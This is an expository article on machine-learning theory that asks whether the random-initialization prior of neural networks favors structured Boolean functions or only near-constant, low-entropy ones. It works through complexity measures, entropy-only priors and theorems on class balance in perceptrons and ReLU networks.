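# Whether neural network priors favor structured functions or only low-entropy, near-constant ones

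## Random networks as a distribution over Boolean functions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train a network by starting from random weights and changing them step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than examples, so they could match the examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give useless answers on new inputs. Yet trained networks often do well on new inputs, and why they do is an old open question in machine learning.

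When researchers draw an untrained network's weights at random and record which function it computes, some functions turn up far more often than others, and the frequent ones tend to be simple. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and his collaborators have argued since 2018 that this bias toward simplicity explains much of the success of neural networks. The main objection is that many of these simple functions give nearly every input the same output. A bias toward such functions would explain little about how networks learn structured ones.

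### Drawing a function at random

Most of the work uses functions small enough to write out in full. A Boolean function takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. With n = 7 there are 2^7 = 128 inputs. A function's outputs, listed in numerical order of input from 0000000 to 1111111, form a string of 128 digits that identifies the function completely. (For n = 2, the string 0110 represents the function that returns 1 only when its two bits differ.) Each of the 128 digits can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38.

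A network computes a Boolean function if its output counts as 1 when positive and as 0 otherwise. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the threshold term, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, which has about 2,000 weights and threshold terms. They trained it on 1,000 Boolean functions picked uniformly at random, and it reproduced every one, so it seems able to compute nearly all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs.

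Now choose a probability distribution for the weights, for example an independent bell curve for each. This induces a distribution over functions, the prior:

P(f) = ∫ 1[network with weights θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 when the weights θ give the function f and 0 when they do not, so P(f) is the share of weight space, weighted by p, that f occupies. Many weight settings give the same f, because a small change to a weight often leaves all 128 outputs on the same side of the cutoff. To estimate P(f), researchers draw weights from p, run the network on all 128 inputs, and record the table of outputs. They repeat this many times (10^8 in the 2018 paper) and use the fraction of tables that match f as the estimate. If every function were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly not contain the same table twice.

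### Why the prior matters for learning

Suppose the network, trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, gets all 64 right. The other 64 outputs are still free, so 2^64 functions, roughly 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another. For any input outside the training set, exactly half of those functions output 1, so a learner that picked uniformly among them would do no better than chance on new inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) includes such an unbiased learner in its experiments for comparison.

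The prior can explain why training finds one function that fits the data rather than another. Brute-force training would draw random weights repeatedly and keep the first network that fits the training set S. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending up with a function f is P(f)/P(S) if f fits S and zero otherwise, where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. If f and g both fit S, and f was a thousand times likelier than g before training, f is still a thousand times likelier afterward.

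Practitioners don't train networks this way. They usually use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples and could in principle favor quite different functions. Mingard and colleagues report that, to first order, it finds functions with about the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, both in the n = 7 system and, in earlier work they cite, across many data sets and network designs. They acknowledge that the training method adds biases of its own. P(f) is relevant to practice because of this approximate match, which has been observed in experiments but not proved.

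An uneven prior helps only if the functions people want to learn are among those it makes likely. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong (a "no free lunch" theorem). It is therefore important to identify which functions the prior favors, and "simple ones" is too vague an answer.

### Class balance and entropy

The crudest fact about a Boolean function is how many inputs it maps to 1. Call this number t, the class balance. For n = 7 it runs from 0, where the table is all zeros, to 128, where it is all ones. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, convert t into an entropy. With p = t/128,

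H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an evenly split one. Since H depends only on t, rearranging the digits of a table doesn't change it, so H measures how unbalanced the digits are but not whether they form a pattern. Below, "low-entropy" and "near-constant" both describe a function whose t is close to 0 or to 128.

F_t is the set of functions that a given network can compute and that map exactly t inputs to 1. For a network that can compute every function, F_1 contains 128 functions, one for each input that could be mapped to 1. For a perceptron without a threshold term, which has no hidden layer and just checks whether a weighted sum of the input bits is positive, F_1 contains only 7. If an input gives a positive sum, at least one of its active bits must have a positive weight, so the input with only that bit active also gives a positive sum.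 The only input mapped to 1 must therefore be one of the 7 with a single active bit.

The sets F_t differ greatly in size. If the network can compute every Boolean function of its inputs, F_t contains C(128, t) functions, the number of ways to place t ones in 128 positions. There are 8,128 functions with t = 2 and about 2.4 × 10^37 with t = 64. More than 99 percent of all Boolean functions on seven bits have t between 47 and 81, and fewer than one in 10^25 have t ≤ 8 or t ≥ 120.

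This makes it important to distinguish the probability that a random network has class balance t from the probability that it computes a particular function f. The average of P(f) over F_t is the probability of t divided by the size of F_t. If every t were about equally likely, a near-constant function would on average be vastly more probable than a balanced one, because the same probability would be divided among far fewer functions. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that every t from 0 to 127 is equally likely for the perceptron without a threshold term.

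### Two ways to measure simplicity

The ideal measure of a table's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the table. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers use stand-ins.

The most common one in this literature is Lempel-Ziv complexity, K_LZ, which borrows its method from file compression. The algorithm reads the table from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch that has not yet appeared earlier in the table, and an earlier appearance may overlap the word itself. Take two tables for n = 3, both with four ones:

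- 01010101 splits into 0 | 1 | 010101. From the third digit onward everything repeats what stands two places before it, so the last word runs to the end. That makes 3 words.
- 01100101 splits into 0 | 1 | 10 | 010 | 1, which makes 5 words.

In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) count the words in the table read forward and backward, take the mean, and multiply it by log₂ of the table's length. Each table here has the same word count in both directions, so the alternating one scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the irregular one 3 × 5 = 15. They assign constant tables a score of log₂ of the length instead, because the word count would overstate their complexity.

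K_LZ has two limitations, though neither matters much for separating very simple tables from random ones. First, it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. For n = 7, the function that copies the last bit scores 21 and the function that copies the next-to-last bit scores 28, although they differ only in how the inputs are labeled. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect such effects to be negligible as long as the order is simple. Second, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the measure stretches the top of the scale, so random tables of 128 digits can score above 128.

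The other stand-in, Boolean complexity (K_Bool), avoids the ordering problem. It is the number of binary connectives, such as AND and OR, in the shortest logical formula that expresses the function. It does not count negations.

Three functions on seven bits show how these quantities can diverge. The first is the AND of all seven bits, whose table is 127 zeros followed by a single 1. The second copies the last bit, so its table is 0101…01. The third has a balanced table with its 64 ones placed at random.

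| Function | t | H | K_LZ | K_Bool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all seven bits | 1 | 0.07 | 17.5 | 6 |
| Single-bit function | 64 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Random balanced table | 64 | 1 | roughly 145 | at least 15, almost always |

The 145 is an estimate based on about twenty words for a typical random table. The 15 comes from a counting argument, since formulas with 14 or fewer connectives can cover only a small fraction of the balanced tables. The single-bit function has maximum entropy, like the random table, but it is at the bottom on both measures of complexity, next to the AND function. The two complexity measures differ on which of those two functions is simpler. By number of connectives it is the single-bit function, because copying a bit needs none.

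### Near-constant functions are always simple

The AND function scores so low for a general reason. You can specify any function with t ones in its table by numbering all such functions and giving its number. This takes about log₂ C(128, t) bits, plus a few more to state t, even if the table has no pattern.

Mingard and colleagues proved a version of the same fact for formulas in their 2019 paper. For each input that f maps to 1, write a clause that is true for that input alone, by joining all seven bits, negated where necessary, with six ANDs. Then join the t clauses with t − 1 ORs. The formula has 6t + (t − 1) = 7t − 1 connectives. If the ones are in the majority, the same construction works on the zeros, with AND and OR exchanged. For n bits and any function that is not constant, this gives

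K_Bool(f) ≤ n · min(t, 2^n − t) − 1

| t | Bits to name a function with t ones | Formula bound for n = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 8 | 40 | 55 |
| 32 | 100 | 223 |
| 64 | 124 | 447 |

A function whose truth table has very few ones, or very few zeros, is simple wherever those digits fall. Even a table with eight ones placed at random is far easier to describe than a typical function's table.

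A function with a large t can still be simple. At t = 64 the bound permits 447 connectives, but the single-bit function uses none. Mingard and colleagues give another example in their 2023 preprint, at t = 32. A table with 32 ones followed by 96 zeros has a very short description (return 1 when the first two bits are both 0), while a table with 32 ones in random places generally does not.

The explainer *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, by a co-author of the research, describes perceptrons as biased toward "low-entropy (and thus simple) functions". Low entropy does imply simplicity, but a simple function can have high entropy. A reader who hears only "simple" may picture functions like the single-bit one, which a bias toward low entropy does not make likely.

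### The simplicity-bias bound

The central quantitative claim about random networks is an upper limit on how probable a function of given complexity can be:

P(f) ≲ 2^−(aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as K_LZ, and a > 0 and b are constants that depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. Dingle and colleagues derived the bound by adapting the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory. That theorem says that a universal computer fed random programs produces an output x with probability close to 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity itself. If an ordinary map from inputs to outputs has a short description, so does every probable output, because one can use the map to list all the outputs with their probabilities and then give the probable ones short codewords.

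Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that neural networks meet the condition on the map, because describing the network's layout takes an amount of information that grows only like log n, while a typical Boolean function takes 2^n bits. Dingle and colleagues tested a map that violates the condition, built from a 32 × 32 matrix of random plus and minus ones, which takes many bits to describe. It produced some outputs far more often than others, but how often an output appeared was unrelated to its complexity. Researchers have since reported the predicted pattern in many other systems, including protein structures, finite state machines and dynamical systems, according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*.

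The bound has a rigorous proof only for true Kolmogorov complexity and large outputs; for stand-ins like K_LZ and tables of 128 digits, its support is empirical. It shows that a sufficiently strong bias would have to favor simple functions, but not that a network is biased at all. It is also only an upper limit on probability, so a simple function may be rare. In 10^8 random draws from a smaller system with n = 5, Mingard and colleagues never found the table 1001 repeated eight times. That function is simple and perfectly balanced, returning 1 when the last two bits agree.

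The bound sets no minimum probability for any function, so it cannot show whether a network favors near-constant functions over balanced, structured ones. With the constants that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to their network (a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0), the AND of seven bits could have a probability of up to about 1 in 100 and the single-bit function up to about 1 in 250, while a typical random balanced table could not exceed about 2^−55. The upper limits for the near-constant AND and the structured single-bit function are similar. However, the bound would still hold if the network produced near-constant functions all the time and balanced, structured ones hardly ever. Probability would also fall with complexity in that case, because near-constant functions are all simple. The measured preference for simple functions may therefore be only a preference for extreme t.

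## What a preference for lopsided functions could and could not explain

The objection is that class imbalance explains some or all of the simplicity that researchers measure in random networks. If it explains only some, nearly everything that proponents of simplicity bias claim about learning could still be true. Those claims would have no support, however, if a function's probability depended only on how many inputs it maps to 1, so that class imbalance explained all of the measured simplicity.

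The weak form is not really in dispute, because the researchers who study the bias state it themselves. Mingard and colleagues (2019) combine their theorem on class balance in the perceptron with the fact that near-constant functions have short formulas, and conclude that "from entropy bias alone" the perceptron is much more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. For n = 7, six values of t (0, 1, 2, 126, 127 and 128) guarantee a formula with at most 13 connectives. If all 129 values of t were equally likely, then even without a preference for patterns, nearly 5 percent of random draws would be at least that simple, compared with fewer than one in a billion functions picked uniformly.

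The strong form is more useful as a null hypothesis than as a description of anyone's considered view. Mingard and colleagues' 2019 data already count against it, since they show further preferences among functions with the same t. According to the published *Peer Review File* for the group's 2025 paper, one referee thought a network with seven Boolean inputs was too unrealistic to matter, and another asked what the work added to existing theory about very wide networks. No referee asked how much of the measured simplicity was class imbalance.

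### An example small enough to solve exactly

A perceptron with two inputs and a threshold term has only three parameters, so the probability of each function is a volume that one can calculate by hand. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an online explainer of this research, did so for three functions, with the parameters drawn uniformly from a cube centered on zero. The function that always returns 1 has probability 13/48, OR has 2/48 and AND has 1/48. The same integration for the remaining functions completes the list:

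| Function | t | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 0, 4 | 13/48 |
| AND | 1 | 1/48 |
| The other three functions with a single 1 | 1 | 2/48 |
| Copy or negate one input (four functions) | 2 | 2/48 |
| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0 |
| NAND | 3 | 1/48 |
| The other three functions with a single 0 | 3 | 2/48 |

The two constant functions take up 26/48 (54 percent) of the parameter space, so the weak form is clearly true here. The strong form, read literally, is false, because functions with the same t have different probabilities. But these differences are poor evidence for a preference for structure. AND is half as likely as the other functions with a single 1, even though all four need exactly one connective. Copying an input needs no connectives, yet it is no more likely than OR.

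XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ, has probability zero for another reason, namely that no perceptron can compute it. This limit rules out some functions but doesn't show a preference among the rest, which is a reason for caution about evidence from perceptrons in general. The cleanest test of the strong form uses a network that can compute every Boolean function of its inputs. Any unevenness among functions of equal t then reflects how much of the weight space each one occupies.

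### A prior that depends only on class balance

To see what the strong form would imply, it helps to write down a prior for which it is exactly true. Let N = 2^n be the number of inputs. Choose t uniformly from the N + 1 values 0, 1, …, N, then place t ones at random in the table. Every function with t ones gets the probability

P(f) = 1 / ((N + 1) · C(N, t))

This is an entropy-only prior. Others use different probabilities for t, but all of them split the probability of each t equally among the functions that have it. The flat version is a natural baseline because it closely matches the distribution of t that Mingard and colleagues proved for the perceptron without a threshold term. With N = 128 it gives:

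| Function | t | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 in 129 |
| AND of all seven bits | 1 | 1 in 16,512 |
| One particular random scatter of eight ones | 8 | 5 × 10^−15 |
| Single-bit function | 64 | 3 × 10^−40 |
| One particular random balanced table | 64 | 3 × 10^−40 |

Under this prior, the single-bit function is exactly as probable as a balanced table without any pattern, and about nine times less probable than it would be if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. A patternless scatter of eight ones is about 10^25 times more probable than the single-bit function, although it takes far longer to describe. The prior therefore strongly favors simple functions on average, but it does not favor the kind of simplicity that would help a learner find a rule.

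Even so, this prior satisfies the simplicity-bias bound. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function is at most log₂ C(N, t) bits, the cost of picking it out among the functions with t ones, plus a small constant c. The formula for P(f) then gives

P(f) = 2^(−log₂ C(N, t)) / (N + 1) ≤ 2^(−(K(f) − c)) / (N + 1)

which has the form that the bound requires. A network restricted to constant functions would satisfy the bound too, and so would one restricted to linear functions, though neither could learn much. To explain how a network learns a structured function, one needs a lower limit on that function's probability, or at least a measurement showing that it gets far more than an equal share of the probability for its t.

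### Likely functions and likely draws

"Simplicity bias" can refer to two different claims. The explainer *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* uses the term because P(f) "is higher for simple functions", which compares individual functions. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes the research as showing that simple functions fill most of the parameter space, which would mean that a random draw of parameters will probably produce a simple function. The first claim does not imply the second, because complex functions are so much more numerous.

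The entropy-only prior makes individual simple functions far likelier than individual complex ones, but most of its draws are still fairly complex. Each constant function is about 2 × 10^37 times likelier than any particular balanced one, yet a draw is constant only 1.6 percent of the time. Four in five draws have a t between 13 and 115, where a typical function takes at least 57 bits to specify. In real networks, too, the number of functions grows with complexity, which offsets the falling probability of each.

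Learning depends on both how likely each function is and how many functions fit the data, because a network's prediction for a new input depends on the combined probability of all the fitting functions that give each answer. If a simple function is a thousand times likelier than each complex rival, but a billion rivals fit the training data equally well, the network will rarely learn the simple one. When a network has seen binary labels for 64 of 128 possible inputs, 2^64 functions still fit. For one simple function to have better than even odds, it must be about 2^64 times as likely as the average of the others, or more. We can therefore conclude little from a measured preference for simple functions until we know how large it is and which functions it favors.

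### Predicting from the base rate alone

The flat entropy-only prior has another description that makes its predictions easy to work out. Take a coin whose probability θ of landing on 1 is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Fill in the whole table by flipping this coin once for each input. The probability of getting a particular table with t ones is

∫₀¹ θ^t (1 − θ)^(N − t) dθ = t! (N − t)! / (N + 1)! = 1 / ((N + 1) · C(N, t))

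which is the same prior as before. Training labels are then just flips of the coin, and all that one can learn from them is its bias. If k of m training labels are ones, the same integral gives, for every unseen input x,

P(f(x) = 1) = (k + 1) / (m + 2)

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession, and the input x does not appear on its right-hand side. A spam filter that worked this way would estimate the share of all email that is spam and assign that probability to every message, whatever its content.

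For other entropy-only priors, the formula is a different function of k and m, but it still does not depend on x. These priors give equal probability to all rearrangements of a table, so every unseen input has the same chance of having output 1.

Suppose the target is the single-bit function and the training set is 64 of the 128 inputs, chosen at random. If 32 of the training labels are ones, the rule gives every unseen input a 33/66 probability of being labeled 1, or one half. Usually the split is a little uneven. With 35 ones, the probability is 36/66, or about 55 percent, so the best guess under this prior is 1 for every unseen input. But the target has only 64 ones, so 29 of the 64 unseen inputs are ones, and the guess is right 45 percent of the time.

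The correct answer is always the last bit of the input, which a person would probably notice after seeing 20 examples. Averaged over random training sets, guessing the more common label scores about 46.5 percent, while drawing a function at random from those that fit the training data scores just under 50 percent. More data doesn't help. With 127 labels known, the missing one always belongs to the less common class, so the majority guess is always wrong.

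The result is very different for a lopsided target, such as one that maps six of the 128 inputs to 1. A training set of 64 will contain about three ones, and the rule then gives every unseen input a 6 percent chance of being a 1. Guessing 0 throughout scores about 95 percent, while a learner that treated all functions as equally likely would still score 50 percent. A bias toward low entropy therefore explains a large gain in accuracy. It does not explain how a network could tell which inputs are the rare ones, because guessing 0 throughout misses all of them. High test accuracy is evidence of structure only to the extent that it exceeds the score from guessing the majority class.

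Mingard and colleagues expect low-entropy bias to matter most on imbalanced data of this kind, and they note that practitioners working with such data often want to know more than the overall accuracy. They also suggest that the bias may hurt performance elsewhere. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, seems to make random networks less likely to compute a constant function. They suggest that if it does so by making high-entropy functions more likely, this could help explain why it improves performance on standard data sets, whose classes are usually balanced.

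Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, showed in experiments and in theory that a network's responses early in training match the base rates of the labels and ignore the input. They derived exact solutions for this stage in linear networks with bias terms. A learner with an entropy-only prior would never leave this stage. The networks they studied go on to learn the target function, so something beyond the base rate guides the rest of training, though their result doesn't show whether it comes from the prior or from the training method.

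### The connection with "no free lunch"

No prior works everywhere, and the failure on the single-bit target is an example. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a chapter on attempts to define a universal method of prediction, describes a similar limit on learning algorithms as a basic lesson of machine learning. Every algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and cause failure in others. The chapter adds that exact statements of this lesson depend on how one defines the learning problem and success. An entropy-only prior assumes that labels outside the training set occur at about the same rate as labels inside it, which is enough for the 95-to-5 target but doesn't help with the single-bit one.

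The familiar "no free lunch" theorem for classification averages over all possible targets with equal weight. A stronger version holds for targets drawn from any entropy-only prior. After training, every unseen input has the same probability q of being a 1. Suppose a learner predicts 1 for r of the u unseen inputs and 0 for the others. Its expected accuracy on them is

(r · q + (u − r) · (1 − q)) / u

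q depends only on r, whichever inputs the learner picks. The learner's best strategy is to predict the more probable label everywhere, which gives an accuracy of q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. In the no-free-lunch theorem all tables are equally likely, so q is one half whatever r is.

If real tasks came from an entropy-only prior, a deep network, a decision tree and a lookup table with a default answer would therefore all have the same maximum accuracy. Real tasks evidently don't come from such a prior, since trained networks far exceed the base rate on many of them. So the tasks have structure beyond their class balance, and networks have some preference that suits it. The argument doesn't show whether that preference is already present in the random network or comes from the training method. Proponents of simplicity bias attribute it mostly to the random network, so the strong form of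 the objection would seriously damage their account.

Saying that neural network priors favor simple functions does not identify what they prefer, because every prior favors simple functions under some definition of "simple". The dispute is over whether the functions that random networks favor have anything in common besides their class balance.

### What training data remove

The main reply to the objection is that training eliminates every function that gets an example wrong, no matter how probable it was. A training set with at least one 0 and one 1 eliminates both constant functions, and one with 32 zeros and 32 ones also eliminates every function with t below 32 or above 96.

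Once the training data contain two different labels, no constant function fits them, and predictions depend only on the relative probabilities of the functions that still fit. Suppose one network computes a constant function in 99.9 percent of random draws, and a second never computes a constant function but is a thousand times likelier to compute each of the others. Their priors are very different, but the two networks make identical predictions after seeing two different labels, because multiplying all the remaining probabilities by the same factor doesn't change their relative sizes. So a network can have a very strong bias toward constant functions and still learn structured ones well.

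The reply defeats the argument that the prior can't help with balanced tasks because random networks mostly compute near-constant functions, but it does not defeat the strong form of the objection. Under an entropy-only prior, the functions that survive elimination still have equal probability whenever they have equal t, and the prediction for every unseen input is still the base rate. The reply also removes some of the proponents' evidence, because the most probable functions in a random sample are often constant or nearly so, and mixed labels eliminate those first. Their simplicity is not evidence about the relative weights of the functions that remain.

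How much structure would a prior need? Suppose a network followed the entropy-only prior in all but one of every million random draws, and computed the single-bit function in that one. Train it on examples of the single-bit function with equal numbers of ones and zeros. The entropy-only part of the prior gives a particular set of m such labels the probability 1/((m + 1) · C(m, m/2)), which shrinks by nearly half with each added label. The single-bit function fits every label, so its weight stays at one in a million. The odds change as follows:

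| Training labels | Odds for the single-bit function against everything else |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 to 360 |
| 20 | about 4 to 1 |
| 30 | about 4,800 to 1 |
| 64 | about 10^14 to 1 |

A component that appears in one draw in a million thus determines nearly all of the network's predictions after 30 examples. A function with prior probability P(f) overtakes the patternless alternatives after roughly log₂(1/P(f)) balanced labels, or about 20 labels when P(f) is one in a million. Under the entropy-only prior, log₂(1/P(f)) is about 131 for the single-bit function, but the entire table has only 128 labels, so the function never overtakes them.

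The strong form therefore has its damaging consequences only if it is almost exactly true. Even if class imbalance accounted for 99.9999 percent of what random networks compute, the remainder could still explain how they learn. This makes the objection harder to defend, but it also means that a proponent can't settle the matter by citing what most randomly sampled networks compute. The evidence has to come from the balanced functions, even if they are a tiny part of the sample.

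### Where the two hypotheses differ

An entropy-only prior and a prior that favors structure can produce the same distribution of t and similar plots of probability against complexity, as long as t is free to vary. Their predictions diverge in other measurements. For a network with seven inputs that can compute every Boolean function:

| Measurement | Entropy-only prior | Prior that also favors structure |
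|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of two functions with the same t | Equal | Higher for the more structured one |
| Balanced functions in 10^8 random draws | Practically no function appears twice | A few simple ones appear repeatedly |
| Chance that flipping one input bit changes the output of a balanced function | 50.4 percent, the same as for any two inputs | Lower, if the structure takes the form of nearby inputs sharing a label |
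| Accuracy on unseen inputs for a simple balanced target | About 50 percent or less, however much data | Rises with more data |
| Accuracy on unseen inputs for a lopsided target | That of the majority guess | Higher, if the rare class follows a simple rule |

In a table with 64 ones, each input can be paired with 127 others, and 64 of those have the other label, which gives the figure of 50.4 percent. The single-bit function is far lower, at 14 percent on average, because flipping one of its seven bits always changes the output and flipping any of the other six never does.

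Shuffling provides a control for several of these tests. It randomly rearranges the digits in the table of each function that a random network produces, which leaves t unchanged. If the prior depends only on class balance, the shuffled tables will have the same distribution as the originals, in complexity and in every other respect, so any systematic difference must come from something other than t.

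Sampling random networks at a fixed t isolates the prior, but a preference found that way might be too weak to help on any realistic task, or might favor the wrong functions. Training experiments measure learning directly, but a network might beat the base rate because of the training method. To rule that out, experimenters must also compare the trained network with random networks that happen to fit the same data.

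## Theorems on class balance in random networks

For some random networks, one can calculate the exact probability of each class balance. The central theorem, which Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019, is that for a perceptron without a threshold term, every class balance t from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. Later theorems cover networks with hidden layers, most of which are more biased toward constant outputs.

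### The uniform law for the perceptron

The perceptron's weighted sum is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each input bit is 0 or 1. The all-zero input has a sum of 0 and so always gets the output 0, which is why t cannot reach 2^n. The theorem assumes that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the probability of the weights unchanged. Independent normal distributions centered on zero meet this condition, and so does a uniform distribution on a cube centered on zero.

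To prove the theorem, draw the weights in two steps: first their sizes (absolute values), then their signs. By assumption, all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely. It is therefore enough to show that, for any given sizes, the 2^n sign patterns produce 2^n different values of t. For n = 2, with sizes a₁ < a₂, a table covers every case:

| Signs of w₁, w₂ | Sum for input 10 | Sum for input 01 | Sum for input 11 | t |
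|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, − | −a₁ | −a₂ | −a₁ − a₂ | 0 |
| +, − | a₁ | −a₂ | a₁ − a₂, negative | 1 |
| −, + | −a₁ | a₂ | a₂ − a₁, positive | 2 |
| +, + | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | 3 |

For general n, let S be the set of positions with positive weights, and let a(S) be the total size of those weights. An input is also a set of positions, namely the set X of its active bits. Its weighted sum is the total size of the positions it shares with S, minus the total size of its other positions:

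w·x = a(X ∩ S) − a(X \ S)

Now let U be the set of positions that belong to S or to X but not to both. You get U from S by removing the positions shared with X and adding the rest of X, so

a(U) = a(S) − a(X ∩ S) + a(X \ S) = a(S) − w·x

The network therefore outputs 1 exactly when a(U) is smaller than a(S). Different inputs X give different sets U, so as X runs through all 2^n inputs, U runs through all 2^n subsets of positions. So t is the number of subsets with a smaller total than S, which is the rank of S, counting from 0, when all subsets are ordered from smallest total to largest. Each sign pattern corresponds to one subset, and each rank from 0 to 2^n − 1 occurs once, which proves the theorem.

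For example, if the weights have absolute values 1, 2 and 4, the eight subset totals are the integers from 0 to 7, so t is the sum of the positive weights. The weights (1, −2, 4) give t = 1 + 4 = 5.

The argument requires all the subset totals to differ. This is practically certain when the weights' sizes vary continuously, but can fail otherwise. For example, if n = 2 and each weight is either +1 or −1, the four sign patterns give t = 0, 1, 1 and 3, so t = 2 never occurs.

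### Why a uniform t favors near-constant functions

Every t has the same total probability, so the average function in F_t has probability 2^−n divided by the number of functions in F_t. For small t, the ranking argument also lets one count those functions. With n = 7:

| t | Functions in F_t | Average probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 128 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 in 896 |
| 2 | 42 | 1 in 5,376 |
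| 3 | 126 | 1 in 16,128 |

The sets are larger still for intermediate t. For a perceptron with n = 5, Mingard and colleagues found 370 functions with t = 16, compared with 5 for t = 1. They expect the same pattern for every n but give no general proof.

Unlike the simplicity-bias bound, the theorem shows that a preference exists, because it derives one from the distribution of the weights.

The same proof works for any group of inputs that keeps certain bits at 0. For example, among the 64 inputs whose last bit is 0, the number that the perceptron maps to 1 is uniform from 0 to 63, so all 64 map to 0 with probability 1/64. Half of the table then follows a simple rule, but this doesn't by itself show a preference for structure, because an entropy-only prior gives the same probability. If the all-zero input always has output 0, and flips of a coin with an unknown, uniformly distributed bias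 determine the other outputs, then the chance that 63 particular flips all give 0 is also 1/64. Mingard and colleagues noted that they couldn't separate the effect of entropy bias in these cases from that of a further preference.

### Threshold terms

A tiny threshold term b matters only for the all-zero input, whose sum is otherwise exactly 0. That input now gets the output 1 half the time, which makes the constant-0 function (t = 0) less likely. For n = 7, the probability of t = 0 halves from 1/128 to 1/256, and t = 128 becomes possible with probability 1/256.

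Larger threshold terms have the opposite effect. When the magnitude of b exceeds the combined magnitude of the weights that could change the sign of the sum, every input gets the same output. As the standard deviation of b grows, the probability of each constant function approaches one half. With n = 7, weights of standard deviation 1 and a threshold term of standard deviation 10, each constant function has a probability of about 39 percent. The two-input perceptron with all three parameters drawn from the same range is an intermediate case. Its exact function probabilities add up to 13/48, 7/48, 8/48, 7/48 and 13/48 for t = 0 to 4, so t = 0 and t = 4 are each more likely than any value between them.

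### How ReLU layers push t to the extremes

Most results on deeper networks concern rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. The theory is simplest when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Over random draws of the weights, the network's outputs for any set of inputs then follow a joint normal distribution centered on zero, and the probability of each labeling of those inputs depends only on the correlations between the outputs.

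In a perceptron without a threshold term and with independent bell-curve weights, the correlation ρ between the sums for two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them. The inputs 0000001 and 0000010 are at right angles, so ρ = 0. Two inputs get different labels when the network's dividing plane falls between them. A random plane through the origin separates two directions at angle θ with probability θ/π, so

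P(same label) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

An infinitely wide ReLU layer without threshold terms changes the correlation to

ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) · ρ] / π

For every ρ below 1, ρ′ is larger than ρ. The reason is that ReLU outputs are never negative, so the layer squeezes all inputs into one corner of space, where no two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. Starting from two uncorrelated inputs:

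| Hidden ReLU layers | Correlation ρ | Chance of the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 percent |
| 1 | 0.318 | 60.3 percent |
| 2 | 0.494 | 66.4 percent |
| 3 | 0.605 | 70.7 percent |
| 8 | 0.834 | 81.4 percent |

As the number of layers L grows, the network converges slowly to a constant function. Expanding the map near ρ = 1 shows that two inputs get different labels with probability roughly 3/L for large L. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated still get different labels nearly 3 percent of the time after 100 layers.

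Depth has this effect only when the hidden units are nonlinear. If they pass on their sums unchanged, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and Mingard and colleagues showed that t then has the same distribution as in a perceptron.

Their main theorem on depth compares two infinitely wide ReLU networks that differ by one hidden layer. It assumes independent Gaussian weights and applies to any finite set of inputs, Boolean or not. Without bias terms, the average entropy of the deeper network's function is no higher than that of the shallower network's, and it is strictly lower if any two inputs have a correlation below 1. The same holds with bias terms if their standard deviation exceeds 1. If their standard deviation is below 1, the theorem guarantees the decrease only after some number of layers.

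The proof follows from the correlation map. Let t be the number of inputs labeled 1. Higher correlations make it more likely that all the inputs in any given group get the label 1. The average of t^q is the sum of these probabilities over all groups of q inputs (with repeats allowed), so it rises for every q above 1. The average of t stays at half the number of inputs, since each input is equally likely to get either label. The distribution of t therefore spreads from the middle toward both ends, which lowers the average entropy.

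The paper's appendix has a sign error in this last step. Its Lemma H.8 has the average entropy increasing when these averages rise, which would contradict the theorem. The authors expand p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs labeled 1, but that expression is minus the entropy. Since swapping all the labels doesn't change their probabilities, the correct expansion is

E[H] · ln 2 = 1 − 2 · Σ E[p^k] / (k(k − 1)), summed over k = 2, 3, 4, …

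Every term in the sum is subtracted, so larger averages do mean lower entropy, and the theorem stands.

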